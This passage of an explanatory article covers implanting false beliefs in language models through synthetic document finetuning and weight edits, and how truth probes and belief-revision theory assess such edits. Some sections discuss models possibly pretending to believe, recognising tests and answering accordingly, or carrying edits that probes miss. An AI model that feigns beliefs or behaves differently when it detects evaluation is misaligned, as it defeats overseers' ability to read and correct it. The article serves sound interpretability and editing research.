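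Prompting also passed the standard probe test, which is a reason to distrust the test. The prompted models often abandoned the same facts after a three-sentence warning, so the probe isn't detecting a belief that lasts when challenged. It may be detecting something closer to what the model treats as true in the current conversation. Consistent with this, adding the warning lowered the probe's score more for prompted facts than for SDF facts.

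#### A stricter probe

A standard probe's training data contains no implanted facts, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether any direction could separate implanted falsehoods from truths if the probe was trained on both. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1, and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained the model. They then trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. They included implanted true facts so that the probe would not simply learn to recognise anything that came from synthetic documents.

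An example with two activations shows how this can detect what the standard probe misses. Suppose the first activation tracks whether the model treats a statement as true, and the second tracks whether the model treats the statement as odd.

| Statement | Activations | Standard probe, w = (1, 0) | Stricter probe, w = (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | (1, 0) | 1: true | 1: true |
| Ordinary falsehood | (−1, 0) | −1: false | −1: false |
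| Implanted egregious falsehood | (1, 1) | 1: true | −1: false |
| Implanted plausible falsehood | (1, 0) | 1: true | 1: true |

The standard probe doesn't use the second number because it doesn't help classify the ordinary statements, whereas the stricter probe learns to subtract it. But if a plausible falsehood produces the same activations as a truth, no choice of w can distinguish them.

The real results followed this pattern. The stricter probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, regardless of the editing method. It missed all the false facts SDF had implanted about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about events shortly before, probably because Llama's training data contained little or nothing that contradicted them. For example, the data didn't cover how the Syrian uprising ended, so a false report left the same kind of trace in the model as a true one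 would have.

The probe can flag an edited fact as false even if the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues broke the stricter probe down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features. Some features responded to falsehoods, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal rather than surprising. The synthetic documents were full of words expressing surprise, so the probe may partly have been detecting their style. An edit that the probe misses may still have left a trace, since the test used only one kind of classifier at one layer of a small model.

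Slocum and colleagues want the model to believe the edit, so they count a probe's mistakes as a sign of success. For someone trying to read the model's beliefs, the same mistakes mean the probe has failed. The stricter probe works better for that purpose, but it must be trained on a list of known implanted facts, which the person who made the edits would have but an outside inspector probably would not.

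### Could the model be playing a believer?

A model could pass many of these tests by pretending to believe the edited fact. One researcher who repeated Wang and colleagues' experiments trained Llama 3.3 on 10,000 documents about the false claim that honey spoils. The trained model scored between about 50 and 80 percent on their four measures of belief. Llama 3.3 without this training scored 100 percent on all four when instructed to pretend that the claim was true, so these measures can't by themselves distinguish belief from pretence.

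The same researcher proposed a way to tell pretending from sincere belief. Developers train models to avoid harming people, so a model that is only pretending should stop when someone is about to get hurt, while a sincere believer would see no danger and continue. The first attempt used the claim that undiluted bleach makes a good sports drink, and tested the model with users who were plainly about to drink some. The result was inconclusive, apparently because the model had never learned the claim properly. A cleaner test would implant a claim that is harmless by itself and becomes dangerous only in combination with another fact. For example, a model could be trained to believe that uranium is lighter than air, then tested on whether it advises a user against jumping off a roof on a uranium surfboard.

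Slocum and colleagues got a clearer result from their own version of the test. When a wrong answer would have caused real harm, a model told to pretend gave the false answer much less often than an SDF model, both for subtle facts and for events before the training data ended. The instruction to pretend also lost much of its effect when they asked the model to scrutinise its answers. This is the best evidence that SDF does more than assign a role. It isn't conclusive, because models sometimes stay in character even when that could cause harm. DeepSeek's R1, for example, went along with a harmful request inside a scenario that the prompt had labelled as fiction.

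#### Playing oneself

The ordinary assistant may itself be a character. The language model would then be predicting what "Qwen" or "Claude" would say, and an edit would change that prediction without changing what the underlying model takes to be true. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this with a variant of SDF. The experimenters trained the model on about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim and that the claim is false. One such claim was that lipoic acid plays no part in how a certain enzyme works. If the model merely predicts its character, it should repeat Qwen's mistake when the prompt calls it Qwen and answer correctly when the prompt calls it Claude. If the model is the character and knows the claim is false, it should answer correctly under either name.

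The model learned that Qwen supposedly held the false belief, regardless of the name its prompt gave it. It stated the false claim most often when told to roleplay as Qwen, moderately often when addressed as Qwen, and less often under other names. It made the mistake much less often when doing so could hurt someone, as with a claim about the conditions in which a toxic gas forms. Placing the documents in the prompt instead of training on them had no such effect. The experimenters had expected more imitation and regard this as a negative result. They also note that "You are Qwen3" may work as an instruction to roleplay.

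Some of what looks like belief in an edited model could therefore be the model acting as its usual self. This probably doesn't explain most of the apparent belief, at least in this model, because the act was inconsistent even when thousands of documents described what Qwen was supposed to get wrong, and ordinary SDF documents about cakes don't mention the model at all.

### Is the belief only a surface layer?

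When SDF first appeared, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the beliefs it instilled would be brittle. He expected them to sit in a surface layer of the model's responses, while the part that predicts text still distinguished synthetic-sounding documents from others. He compared the models to Soviet party members who learned the claims in *Pravda* and repeated them on the right occasions, though a little honest reflection might have exposed many of those claims as lies.

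Samuel Marks, one of the developers of SDF, found the comparison unconvincing because nobody trains these models to recite anything, as party members learned to do. The models train on text that looks like web pages, and the beliefs then appear in conversation. When the developers told a model about the technique and asked it to answer truthfully, it could not identify which of its beliefs were synthetic. Marks agreed that only experiments could settle how brittle the synthetic beliefs were.

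Later experiments support each of them in part. Kulveit was right that models can recognise the documents. Slocum and colleagues asked an unedited Llama to rate them, and it rated most as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs. They also found that training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing SDF, before implanting anything, made it no harder to deceive.

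Marks's claim that models can't pick out their synthetic beliefs needs a qualification. Some SDF models trained without the tag and the web text could name the implanted fact when asked what falsehood they had recently learned. But they named it about as often when asked for a recently learned *truth*. The subject seems to have been salient to them, but they don't seem to have recognized the fact as false.

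Egregious facts behave much as Kulveit predicted, since asking the model for criticism is often enough to bring back the truth. Users can sometimes reason models out of dubious statements that developers trained them to make about themselves, such as that they have no goals. Kulveit therefore expected implanted beliefs more generally to become less stable as models get better at examining their own thinking. Slocum and colleagues found no sign of this up to GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested and one of the most credulous, but models have improved greatly since.

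#### Roger's test

Fabien Roger, who worked on SDF with Marks and later on the prompt-conditioned version with Sutradhar, doubted that questioning would reveal much about a powerful model that understood its situation. Such a model might recognise the test and answer accordingly. He proposed a stricter standard:

1. Implant 100 false facts in a model.
2. Train the model to tell true facts from implanted ones, using 50 of the 100.
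3. Check whether it can now pick out the other 50.

Training keeps the model from just pretending to believe the implanted facts, because it rewards the model for using any trace they share. If the model still can't identify the second 50 implanted facts, then either there is no shared trace or the model can't learn to use it. Roger thought that 2025 models would not meet this standard.

Like this test, the stricter probe learns from known cases and has to generalize to new ones, but it is weaker because it fits only one direction at one layer, whereas Roger would train the whole model. An edit that the probe detects would almost certainly fail Roger's test too, and the probe detects most of the facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted. The recent events that the probe missed might still fail Roger's test. In their own paper, Sutradhar and Roger instead used a tool that turns activations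 into words, and found no sign of disbelief.

Roger wanted a standard for edits that hold, which requires that the model be unable to detect them. Anyone who wants a model's beliefs to be readable should hope that edits fail this standard, because a person who knew of 50 planted falsehoods could then train the model to point out the rest. This method would not find edits that met the standard.

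## Which other beliefs an edit should change

To judge whether an edit worked, people need to know what it should have changed. The model should treat the edited statement as true, but it is much harder to say what should happen to its other beliefs. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, what should the model believe stands in its place in Paris, and should it believe that Gustave Eiffel worked in Italy? The answers don't follow logically from the statement. Philosophers were studying the general problem of how to revise beliefs long before anyone edited a language model.

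### Making room for a new belief

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, W. V. Quine (1951) compared everything people believe to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with their beliefs, people have to change something, but they have a lot of choice about what. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street and then finds none would normally give up that belief, but he could keep it by deciding he was hallucinating. Quine held that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they make drastic enough changes elsewhere. He thought even the laws of logic could be revised, so the connections between beliefs can change too.

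An editor chooses a statement that the model must treat as true, and the model's other beliefs then have to change to be consistent with it. If Quine is right, they can change in many different ways to achieve this.

Quine also noticed that people tend to disturb their beliefs as little as possible. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson built a formal theory around this idea, and it took the name AGM from their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains how it works. AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows from them. To accept a new sentence p, the person removes enough from K that it no longer implies the opposite of p, then adds p and its consequences:

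K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ∗ stands for the whole revision, ÷ for removal, + for addition and ¬p for "not p". The result must include p, and it must be consistent unless p contradicts itself. The removal should discard as few beliefs as possible.

Suppose a woman believes that the Eiffel Tower stood in Paris in 1889 and that nobody has moved it since. If she learns that it is in Rome, she has to give up at least one of these beliefs, because together they imply that it is not there. Under AGM, she chooses which. If she considers the two options equally good, she keeps only the beliefs that both options would preserve, so she loses both of these. Gärdenfors proposed that people rank their beliefs by entrenchment, roughly how useful each one is for inquiry and decisions, and give up the least entrenched first. They would then usually give up a single fact before a law of nature. The statement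 "the tower is in Rome" doesn't include this ranking, so the ranking has to come from the person.

Even a complete list of someone's beliefs may not be enough to predict how those beliefs would change. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs independently, but Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy only because he thinks she will do whatever the party does. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. An editor who could read every belief like these in a model would therefore also need to know which ones the model holds because of others before she could predict what an edit would do.

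AGM's basic rules also protect existing beliefs less than the phrase "minimal change" suggests. When a new sentence contradicts what a person believes, the rules allow her to discard everything except that sentence and what follows from it. A person who learned that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could stop believing that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* without breaking any of them. Later theorists added requirements that protect beliefs unrelated to the new sentence. Locality therefore has to be a separate requirement, because an edit can leave a model's beliefs consistent while destroying most of what it knew.

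### Correcting a mistake or recording a change

AGM describes someone who learns more about a world that hasn't changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, argued that recording a change in the world needs different rules. They called correcting beliefs about an unchanged world "revision" and recording a change "update".

Suppose someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If a friend tells her that it is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If he instead tells her that he has just put a book on the table, she should also believe that there is a book there, but she should not rule out the magazine, because it may have been there already.

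For an update, the reasoner works out how the change would have altered each situation that might have held beforehand, then believes whatever is true in all the results. If the table first held a magazine, it now holds both items. If it first held a book, it still has no magazine. She therefore has no belief either way about whether the magazine is there.

The statement "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" could correct an error or record a change. If it corrects an error, it suggests that the tower was always in Rome and that many histories of Paris are wrong, whereas a change would not affect those histories. Real edits have the same ambiguity. An editor who adds that the newest iPhone is the iPhone 17 is recording a change, so the model should still believe that an earlier iPhone was once the newest.

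Martin and Van Durme test revision and update separately in documents. They treat additions to Wikipedia from its other languages as revision, and changes to outdated reports as update. They also observe that edits to a model's weights leave no readable record of which claims changed. With a document, a reviewer can at least see whether a new sentence replaced the history or was added to it.

### Two small numbers

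Bayesian updating shows how much can depend on beliefs that nobody has read. A Bayesian reasoner gives each possible account of the world a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. When she learns a statement, she discards the accounts that contradict it and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one again.

Suppose a model considers three accounts of the Eiffel Tower. The tower stood at the 1889 Paris fair in the first and third but not in the second.

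| Account | Weight before | Weight after learning that the tower is in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel built it in Paris, and it is still there | 0.9996 | 0 |
| Eiffel built it in Rome | 0.0003 | 0.75 |
| Eiffel built it in Paris, and someone later moved it to Rome | 0.0001 | 0.25 |

After the edit, the probability that the tower stood at the fair is

0.0001 / (0.0003 + 0.0001) = 0.25

If we swap the two small weights, so that the model assigns a move three times the probability of construction in Rome, the same edit makes the probability that the tower was at the fair 0.75. This model will probably answer that the tower was at the fair, and the first model that it was not, although both have reasoned perfectly.

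Hardly anyone could have predicted this. Before the edit, the first model assigned a probability of 0.9997 to the tower having stood at the fair, and the second assigned 0.9999, so both would have answered yes every time anyone was likely to ask. Training also does little to determine which of these probabilities a model ends up with, because the difference changes the training loss by only about 0.0002 each time a text says that the tower stood at the fair.

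An editor could instead ask the model in advance how the tower would have got to Rome if it were there. The philosopher F. P. Ramsey suggested that to believe "if p, then q" is to be disposed to believe q after accepting p. If that held for language models, an editor could use hypothetical questions to predict an edit's effects before making it. But Gärdenfors proved that this rule conflicts with a set of plausible requirements on belief revision, partly because a revision can change hypothetical beliefs as well as other beliefs. For example, a hotel guest who stops believing that the man next door is deaf starts believing that a trumpet at midnight would wake the man. Finetuning is also not guaranteed to change a model's beliefs as its answers to hypothetical questions suggest.

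### What an editing request leaves out

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems with the way researchers edit models. Several arise because a statement doesn't determine which other beliefs should change, as in the tower example. Others concern how to test an edit, and whether language models have beliefs that can change in the way theories of belief revision assume.

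Hase and colleagues use a puzzle about ravens to show why background beliefs matter. Suppose every raven that anyone has seen is black, and only one object in the world remains unseen. If it turns out to be a green apple, all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, seeing a green apple is almost no evidence that all ravens are black. Two rational people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation if they disagree about how many objects remain unseen. Likewise, a surprising answer from an edited model might come from bad reasoning, or from good reasoning with an unusual background belief. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked which of these was the cause.

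Some statements leave several possibilities open even when the background is clear. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Similarly, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, it would be unclear where he lived instead. People who write test questions have to mark one answer as correct, or assign a probability to each, with little to guide them.

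With more extreme edits, people can't even list the possible consequences. If the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock, or what the history of the solar system would have been. Hase and colleagues write that such edits "have consequences that are entirely unknown to us". They still want models to accept these edits in tests, because a method that can change the most central beliefs should be able to change any others. But because the consequences are unknown, the results of these most demanding tests are also the hardest to judge.

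Researchers also tend to present a statement such as "The Space Needle is in London" without a source, evidence or conversation, though a person would want to know who said so. A model that serves the public should sometimes doubt what people tell it, so it may need to accept a request from a developer and refuse the same request from a stranger. Recent theories of belief change allow such refusals. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, 2026) also allows partial acceptance. In its example, someone tells a robot to move a cup to a table and fill it, but the cup may be broken. If it is, the sensible conclusion is that the cup is on the table but still empty.

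Human judgement doesn't easily fill these gaps. Suppose a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. Most people don't know how likely it should then consider the species to be venomous, and experts may disagree. If half the experts say 10 percent and half say 90 percent, the average is 50 percent, which none of them believes. Some test statements are also too vague for anyone to judge what should follow from them. One collection includes the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck, whose truth depends on what counts as having money left over.

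Models may not have learned to revise beliefs at all. Pretraining rewards them for predicting a fixed body of text, which never requires them to take in a change and adjust their other beliefs. A few more training steps on a sentence about Beyoncé's latest album may therefore only make the model more likely to produce that sentence. Hase and colleagues acknowledge some evidence to the contrary. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and others found that models sometimes learn more from the kind of text that has helped them predict later data, which looks a little like trusting reliable sources.

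An edited model's answers may contradict each other because it answers as different characters, not because the revision failed. Hase told Filan that a model might answer one wording of a question as an educated liberal would, and another as a conservative expert would. An edit could then change one character's beliefs but not the other's. He added that researchers don't yet know what language models treat as evidence, whereas they can take much of this for granted with people and animals.

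### Comparing an edit with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues built a small world in which they could calculate how an edit should change other beliefs, so that they didn't have to rely on people's guesses. They took people, places and teams from Wikidata and wrote rules for how some facts depend on others. For instance, a person's occupation depends partly on where they studied, and an athlete's team depends partly on the position they play. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world, some of them false, and used them to train a language model with 83 million weights from scratch. The model learned more than 90 percent of the 100,000 true facts.

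They also gave the same sentences to a Bayesian program that served as the ideal reasoner. It estimates where a person studied by counting sentences:

P(school) = (1 + number of sentences naming that school) / (the same sum over all schools)

It then estimates their occupation by considering every school they might have attended:

P(job) = Σ P(job | school) × P(school)

Suppose 20 percent of one school's graduates and 90 percent of another's become politicians. If a woman has a 90 percent chance of having attended the first school and a 10 percent chance of having attended the second, she has a 27 percent chance of being a politician. If an edit raises the chance that she attended the second school to 95 percent, her chance of being a politician should rise to about 87 percent.

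Hase and colleagues ran 5,000 such tests. The program counted each edit as 1,000 new sentences, or as just enough to make the new fact 95 percent likely. They edited the language model by finetuning it with a rank-one change to its weights, which other researchers had found competitive with ROME. The results below show how often the model's top answer agreed with the ideal reasoner's for edits that should have changed another answer about the same person or thing.

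| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The fact that depends on it | 97% | 1% |
| The dependent kind of fact about someone or something else | 98% | 98% |

In one test, researchers edited a model to believe that Grace Stone Coates had attended San Salvador University. In the test's world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make the change. It also didn't accept a sentence stating that its new belief was true.

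The score of 1 percent looks worse than random guessing because these tests include only cases where the right answer changed, so a model that keeps all its old answers fails nearly every one. The probabilities are more informative. On the dependent facts, the average gap between the model's probability and the ideal one grew from 0.34 to 0.59. So the edit was very precise, but it left the model with a fact that didn't fit its other beliefs.

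The model was tiny, and even before editing it had not learned what words like "not" and "and" mean. Hase and colleagues expect that larger models might do better. They also acknowledge that they could have chosen a different ideal reasoner. A program built on the assumption that Harvard and Yale graduates have similar careers would have drawn other conclusions from the same sentences, so the right consequences of an edit depend on the reasoner's assumptions even in a world that researchers wrote themselves.

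### How a consistent model could still be strange

Even if a better method passed this test, and an edited model's other beliefs always came to fit the new one, the editor would still have to find out what those other beliefs were.

Suppose an editor makes a model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and this bears on 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Eiffel spoke Italian and whether Paris has a taller monument. She checks 20 of them, and the model answers as she hoped. The other ten could still have up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of answers, or fewer if some contradict the answers she has. Only one combination would remain if the checked answers logically determined the rest, but most facts about the world are more loosely connected, and an edit may also change the connections.

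A perfect consistency test would reject contradictory sets of beliefs and pass all others. It could pass both a model that believes Eiffel built the tower in Rome and a model that believes someone moved it there, so it wouldn't show which beliefs a model has. An edited model could therefore pass every check and still have alien beliefs, meaning a coherent set that nobody intended or foresaw.

Hase and colleagues come close to this worry when they write about consequences that are unknown to us. But they are concerned that nobody could grade the model's answers, and they don't predict that it would settle into a coherent but alien set of beliefs. The model they observed failed to adjust at all. In his conversation with Filan, Hase warned more generally against treating language models as so human and rational that people forget "how alien they are". He also mentioned a more hopeful idea from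 the AI researcher Chris Olah that models may come to use more human concepts as they solve harder problems.

The figure of 1,024 is a count of possibilities, not a measure of how likely each one is. A model trained on human writing will probably keep most of its ordinary beliefs. Suppose each unchecked claim has a 99 percent chance of turning out as the editor expects, independently of the others. Then all ten will do so about 90 percent of the time. With 1,000 unchecked claims, the chance of no surprises is only about 1 in 23,000, but the expected number of surprises is still just ten. An edit with wide consequences is therefore almost certain to produce a few unforeseen beliefs, but this calculation gives no reason to expect hundreds.

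Checking claims at random can put a likely upper limit on how common surprises are. If an editor draws 20 claims at random from a very large pool and finds no surprises, she can be 95 percent confident that surprises make up less than about 14 percent of the pool, but she won't know which claims they are. In practice, people check the consequences they think of, which are probably the least likely to surprise them.

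### Could anyone recognise alien beliefs?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) gave a reason to doubt that beliefs could be entirely alien. To find out what someone believes in any detail, an interpreter has to translate their words. In Davidson's view, she can translate them only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, since otherwise she would have nothing to match the words against. The more absurd the speaker's beliefs seem, the more likely it is that the interpreter has mistranslated.

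Suppose an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and also claims that Rome lies on the Seine, has the Louvre and is the capital of France. Taken literally, these claims are false but consistent. A better interpretation is that the model now uses "Rome" as a name for Paris, in which case its beliefs are ordinary. Davidson imagined a Minister of Scientific Language who orders people to talk about states of the body instead of feelings. He pointed out that the new phrases might mean the same as the old ones, so the minister couldn't tell from people's vocabulary whether they had changed how they think.

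Davidson's argument is a good one against a model that speaks understandable English and is wrong about nearly everything, but it is much less reassuring about edits. His interpreter can accept many particular errors against a background of shared beliefs, and a large language model has a vast number of ordinary beliefs. All 1,024 combinations leave that background in place. They also use familiar concepts. Davidson found the idea of a different set of concepts unintelligible, but not the idea of a different world described in our own terms. Anyone can understand the belief that Eiffel built his tower in Rome, but an editor first has to discover that the model holds it.

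One could object that some of these beliefs don't exist until someone asks. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson held that when several accounts of a person's beliefs explain their behaviour equally well, there is no fact about which account is right. That may be true of some very fine distinctions. But two models that differ on whether the tower stood at the 1889 fair would give different answers if someone asked, so their behaviour distinguishes them. If a model had internal states that no one could interpret, Davidson would deny that they were beliefs, but they might still affect what the model does.

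People might use another AI system to find and explain the unfamiliar beliefs. Davidson imagines a similar case, in which we understand Saturnian but not Plutonian and rely on a Saturnian to translate. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating at all. Similarly, if one language model is used to explain another's beliefs, people need an independent way to check the explanation.

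### Describing the intended world more fully

Editors can also make an edit less ambiguous by writing a universe context, which describes the intended world in several paragraphs. If it includes the sentence "engineers moved the tower from Paris to Rome in 1950", a model that accepts it should believe that the tower was in Paris before then, whichever of the two small weights was larger. An editor who knew which ten claims were unchecked could settle them with ten more sentences.

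But each addition raises further questions, such as who paid for the move and what Paris built on the empty site. Nobody could write a description of a moon made of cheese that covered everything important.

Some sentences settle many more questions than others. "Nothing before 1950 was different", for example, establishes that all earlier history is unchanged. An editor who wants predictable effects should therefore present a statement as a dated change in the world where possible. No similar sentence can limit the effects of an edit saying that Eiffel built the tower in Rome, because that difference begins in the 1880s and affects every later painting, guidebook and war plan that involved the tower.

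An editor can check the consequences of a true statement against the real world. If the model draws a strange conclusion from a true correction, she can look up the facts and correct that conclusion too. She shouldn't expect one edit to supply facts that don't follow from it, such as whether the new vertebrate is venomous, but she can keep checking the model's beliefs for as long as she likes. If the statement is invented, she can look up only what somebody has written about the invented world.

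## Which other beliefs an edit does change

Researchers measure an edit's side effects by asking the model the same questions before and after the edit. Related beliefs sometimes change as the editor intended, but often they stay the same or the model ends up with contradictory beliefs. An edit can also produce beliefs that are consistent with each other but that nobody foresaw, although there is much less evidence for this. Some edits also do more general damage, such as making the model worse at judging what is real.

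### Belief graphs

Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, made an early attempt to map how beliefs depend on each other. They trained a small model, with about 100 million weights, to mark claims as true or false. They then made the model reverse its verdict on each of 10,444 claims in turn and recorded which other verdicts changed. In the resulting belief graph, each claim is a point, and an arrow runs from one claim to another if reversing the verdict on the first changed the verdict on the second.

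An accurate graph of this kind would help an editor by showing which beliefs a model holds only because of other beliefs, as Bob held his belief about Ms Smith's vote.

Hase and colleagues found 1.88 million arrows, about 180 for each claim, but could see no reason why some beliefs were connected and others were not. For example, one part of the graph includes the claims that Middle-earth is a real place, that the Chrysler Building was always the world's shortest building and that Cinco Paul wrote *Despicable Me 2*. A few claims did seem to be central, since for 5 percent of all claims, editing the claim changed more than 390 others.

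The arrows also did not reliably form chains. If reversing A changes B, and reversing B changes C, then reversing A should change C. This happened in 67 percent of such cases, and in only 24 percent with a second collection of claims.

The models were probably too weak for the belief graph to be very informative. Models of this size gave the same answer to two wordings of a question less than 70 percent of the time, so if having a belief requires answering consistently, they had few beliefs for an edit to change. Hase and colleagues expected belief graphs to become more useful as models became more consistent.

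### A false fact and its neighbours

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a similar test of SDF, in which the experimenter checked a much shorter list of claims by hand. The experimenter trained two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, on three public sets of 40,000 to 80,000 synthetic documents, each set about a different egregious falsehood. The falsehoods were the false baking instructions, the discovery by astronomers of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024, and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on one's location.

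For each falsehood, the experimenter prepared three lists of 20 claims.

| List | Expected effect of the edit | Example for the dwarf planet |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream | More likely, but not certain | School curricula in 2025 have been updated in the natural sciences |
| Negated | Less likely | School curricula in 2025 have not been updated in the natural sciences |
| Control | No change | Sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins |

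The experimenter used a truth probe to assign each of these claims a probability of being true, rather than asking the models about them. This was a mass-mean probe, a particularly simple kind whose direction w is the average of the activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. After training on statements about what Spanish words mean, the probe correctly classified 93.5 percent of statements on other subjects in the unedited 8B model.

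The results below are the probe's average probabilities before and after training. "Target" is the implanted falsehood itself.

| False fact | Claims | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | Target | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
| | Downstream | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| | Negated | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | Target | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.85 → 0.94 |
| | Downstream | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
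| | Negated | 0.38 → 0.38 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Target | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.40 → 0.94 |
| | Downstream | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.44 → 0.60 |
| | Negated | 0.59 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

In the 3B model, the downstream claims became more likely after each of the three edits, but the control claims changed too. In the 8B model, the control claims were more stable, but the downstream claims became more likely only after the edit about mathematics. An editor wants the downstream beliefs to change and the rest to stay the same, and neither model did both reliably.

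Some of these figures are hard to interpret as beliefs. The probe gave the invented dwarf planet a probability of 0.94 in the 3B model before any training, so it was perhaps measuring how plausible the claim sounded. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should also add up to one, so if one falls, the other should rise. In the 8B model, both fell after the cake edit and after the planet edit, which no reasoning from a false fact could justify. The model may have become less sure of everything, or the training may have shifted its activations so that the probe fitted them less well.

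The mathematics edit is the most convincing case of propagation, because both models came to believe the downstream claims more and their negations less. The cake edit also increased the 3B model's belief in the downstream claims, but barely changed its belief in their negations.

The experimenter also found that the firmest beliefs moved most. Downstream claims with probabilities near 0 before the edit rose furthest, and negated claims that started near 1 fell furthest. Under Gärdenfors's theory of entrenchment, by contrast, people would give up their most settled beliefs last. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since a probability of 0.95 has far more room to fall than to rise. But the control claims had the same room to move and showed no such trend, so arithmetic probably isn't the whole explanation. Even when a model is confident in a related belief, an editor can't assume that the belief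 will survive the edit.

### How far the effect reaches

The downstream claims in this study were all fairly close to the edited fact. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) tested how the effect changes as questions get further in meaning from the training text, using two kinds of training. The first used conversations in which people stated liberal or conservative beliefs. The trained models' answers shifted most on direct political questions and less on broader questions about their worldview, so the effect weakened with distance. But the training still changed the models' behavior on a practical task that measured gender bias.

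The second kind of training was SDF on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the attitudes that models expressed when asked directly about these subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks.

The difference in tasks may explain the apparent conflict with Slocum and colleagues, whose SDF models used implanted facts in practical tasks and in Fermi estimates. A theory about which prices traders prefer is obviously useful for repairing a trading program, while a statement that factory farming is cruel has less definite consequences for a task that never mentions factory farming.

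There is therefore good evidence that edits can spread as intended, but mainly for SDF and for questions that depend directly on the edited fact. This evidence comes from several research groups and from both models' answers and their activations.

The best-documented outcome is that an edit spreads too little to other beliefs. Direct weight edits spread too little on the ripple questions in RippleEdits, on the chains of facts in MQuAKE, and in a small artificial world where researchers could calculate the right answer. The 8B model's response to the cake edit is an example from SDF. The evidence is weaker where it is unclear how far an edit should spread. If a model is edited to believe that factory farming is worse than it previously believed, and it still writes the same recipes, the edit may have spread too little, or it may have correctly left an unrelated task unchanged.

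### Keeping the old answer along with the new one

When an edit doesn't change every belief that conflicts with it, the model can accept two incompatible answers. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that this can happen even with the edited fact itself. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, each in ten wordings, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Once a model had learned a fact, they replaced the answer in all ten sentences and trained the model on the new versions.

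The models answered open questions about what cures the disease and yes-or-no questions about whether a named substance was the cure. On the open questions, they switched to the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. On the yes-or-no questions, they accepted the new answer but often still accepted the old one, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state.

The second round of training included no statement that the old answer was wrong, so the models were not directly trained to reject it. Ordinary text often omits such statements too. For example, a news report about a new champion rarely mentions that last year's champion no longer holds the title.

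A model can answer yes to both the old claim and the new one without contradicting itself. A disease can have two cures, so a model that learned of the second might reasonably keep believing in the first. The answers conflict only when just one can be true, as with the winner of an election. The new sentences also didn't make clear whether they were correcting a mistake (a revision) or reporting a change in the world (an update).

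The result also affects how an editor should check an edit. If she asks only "what is the cure?", she will get the new answer and conclude that the old belief is gone. But a user who has read an older article and asks "is Hoibalbali the cure?" may get a yes. Davidson and colleagues found that models generally learn to confirm a fact before they can produce it, and stay able to confirm it for longer when trained further on unrelated text. Yes-or-no questions are therefore better at detecting remnants of an old belief, provided that the model isn't simply agreeing with the question. To reduce the effect of such agreement, Davidson and colleagues also asked about wrong answers and used a grading method designed for that purpose.

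The evidence for contradiction is strong. It comes from models in four families, and an earlier ROME edit had left GPT-2 placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome or Paris depending on the prompt. Davidson and colleagues report the same general dynamics in flagship models from Google and OpenAI, tested on real facts such as weekly song charts, but this evidence is weaker because they could not control what those models had trained on.

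### Coherent beliefs that nobody foresaw

An edit that spread too far in a consistent direction would be harder to notice than one that caused a contradiction. In 2025, Jan Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues reported a case of this, which they called weird generalization. They trained a model to give the names people used for birds in the nineteenth century. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), the model then acted as if it came from the nineteenth century in other respects too.

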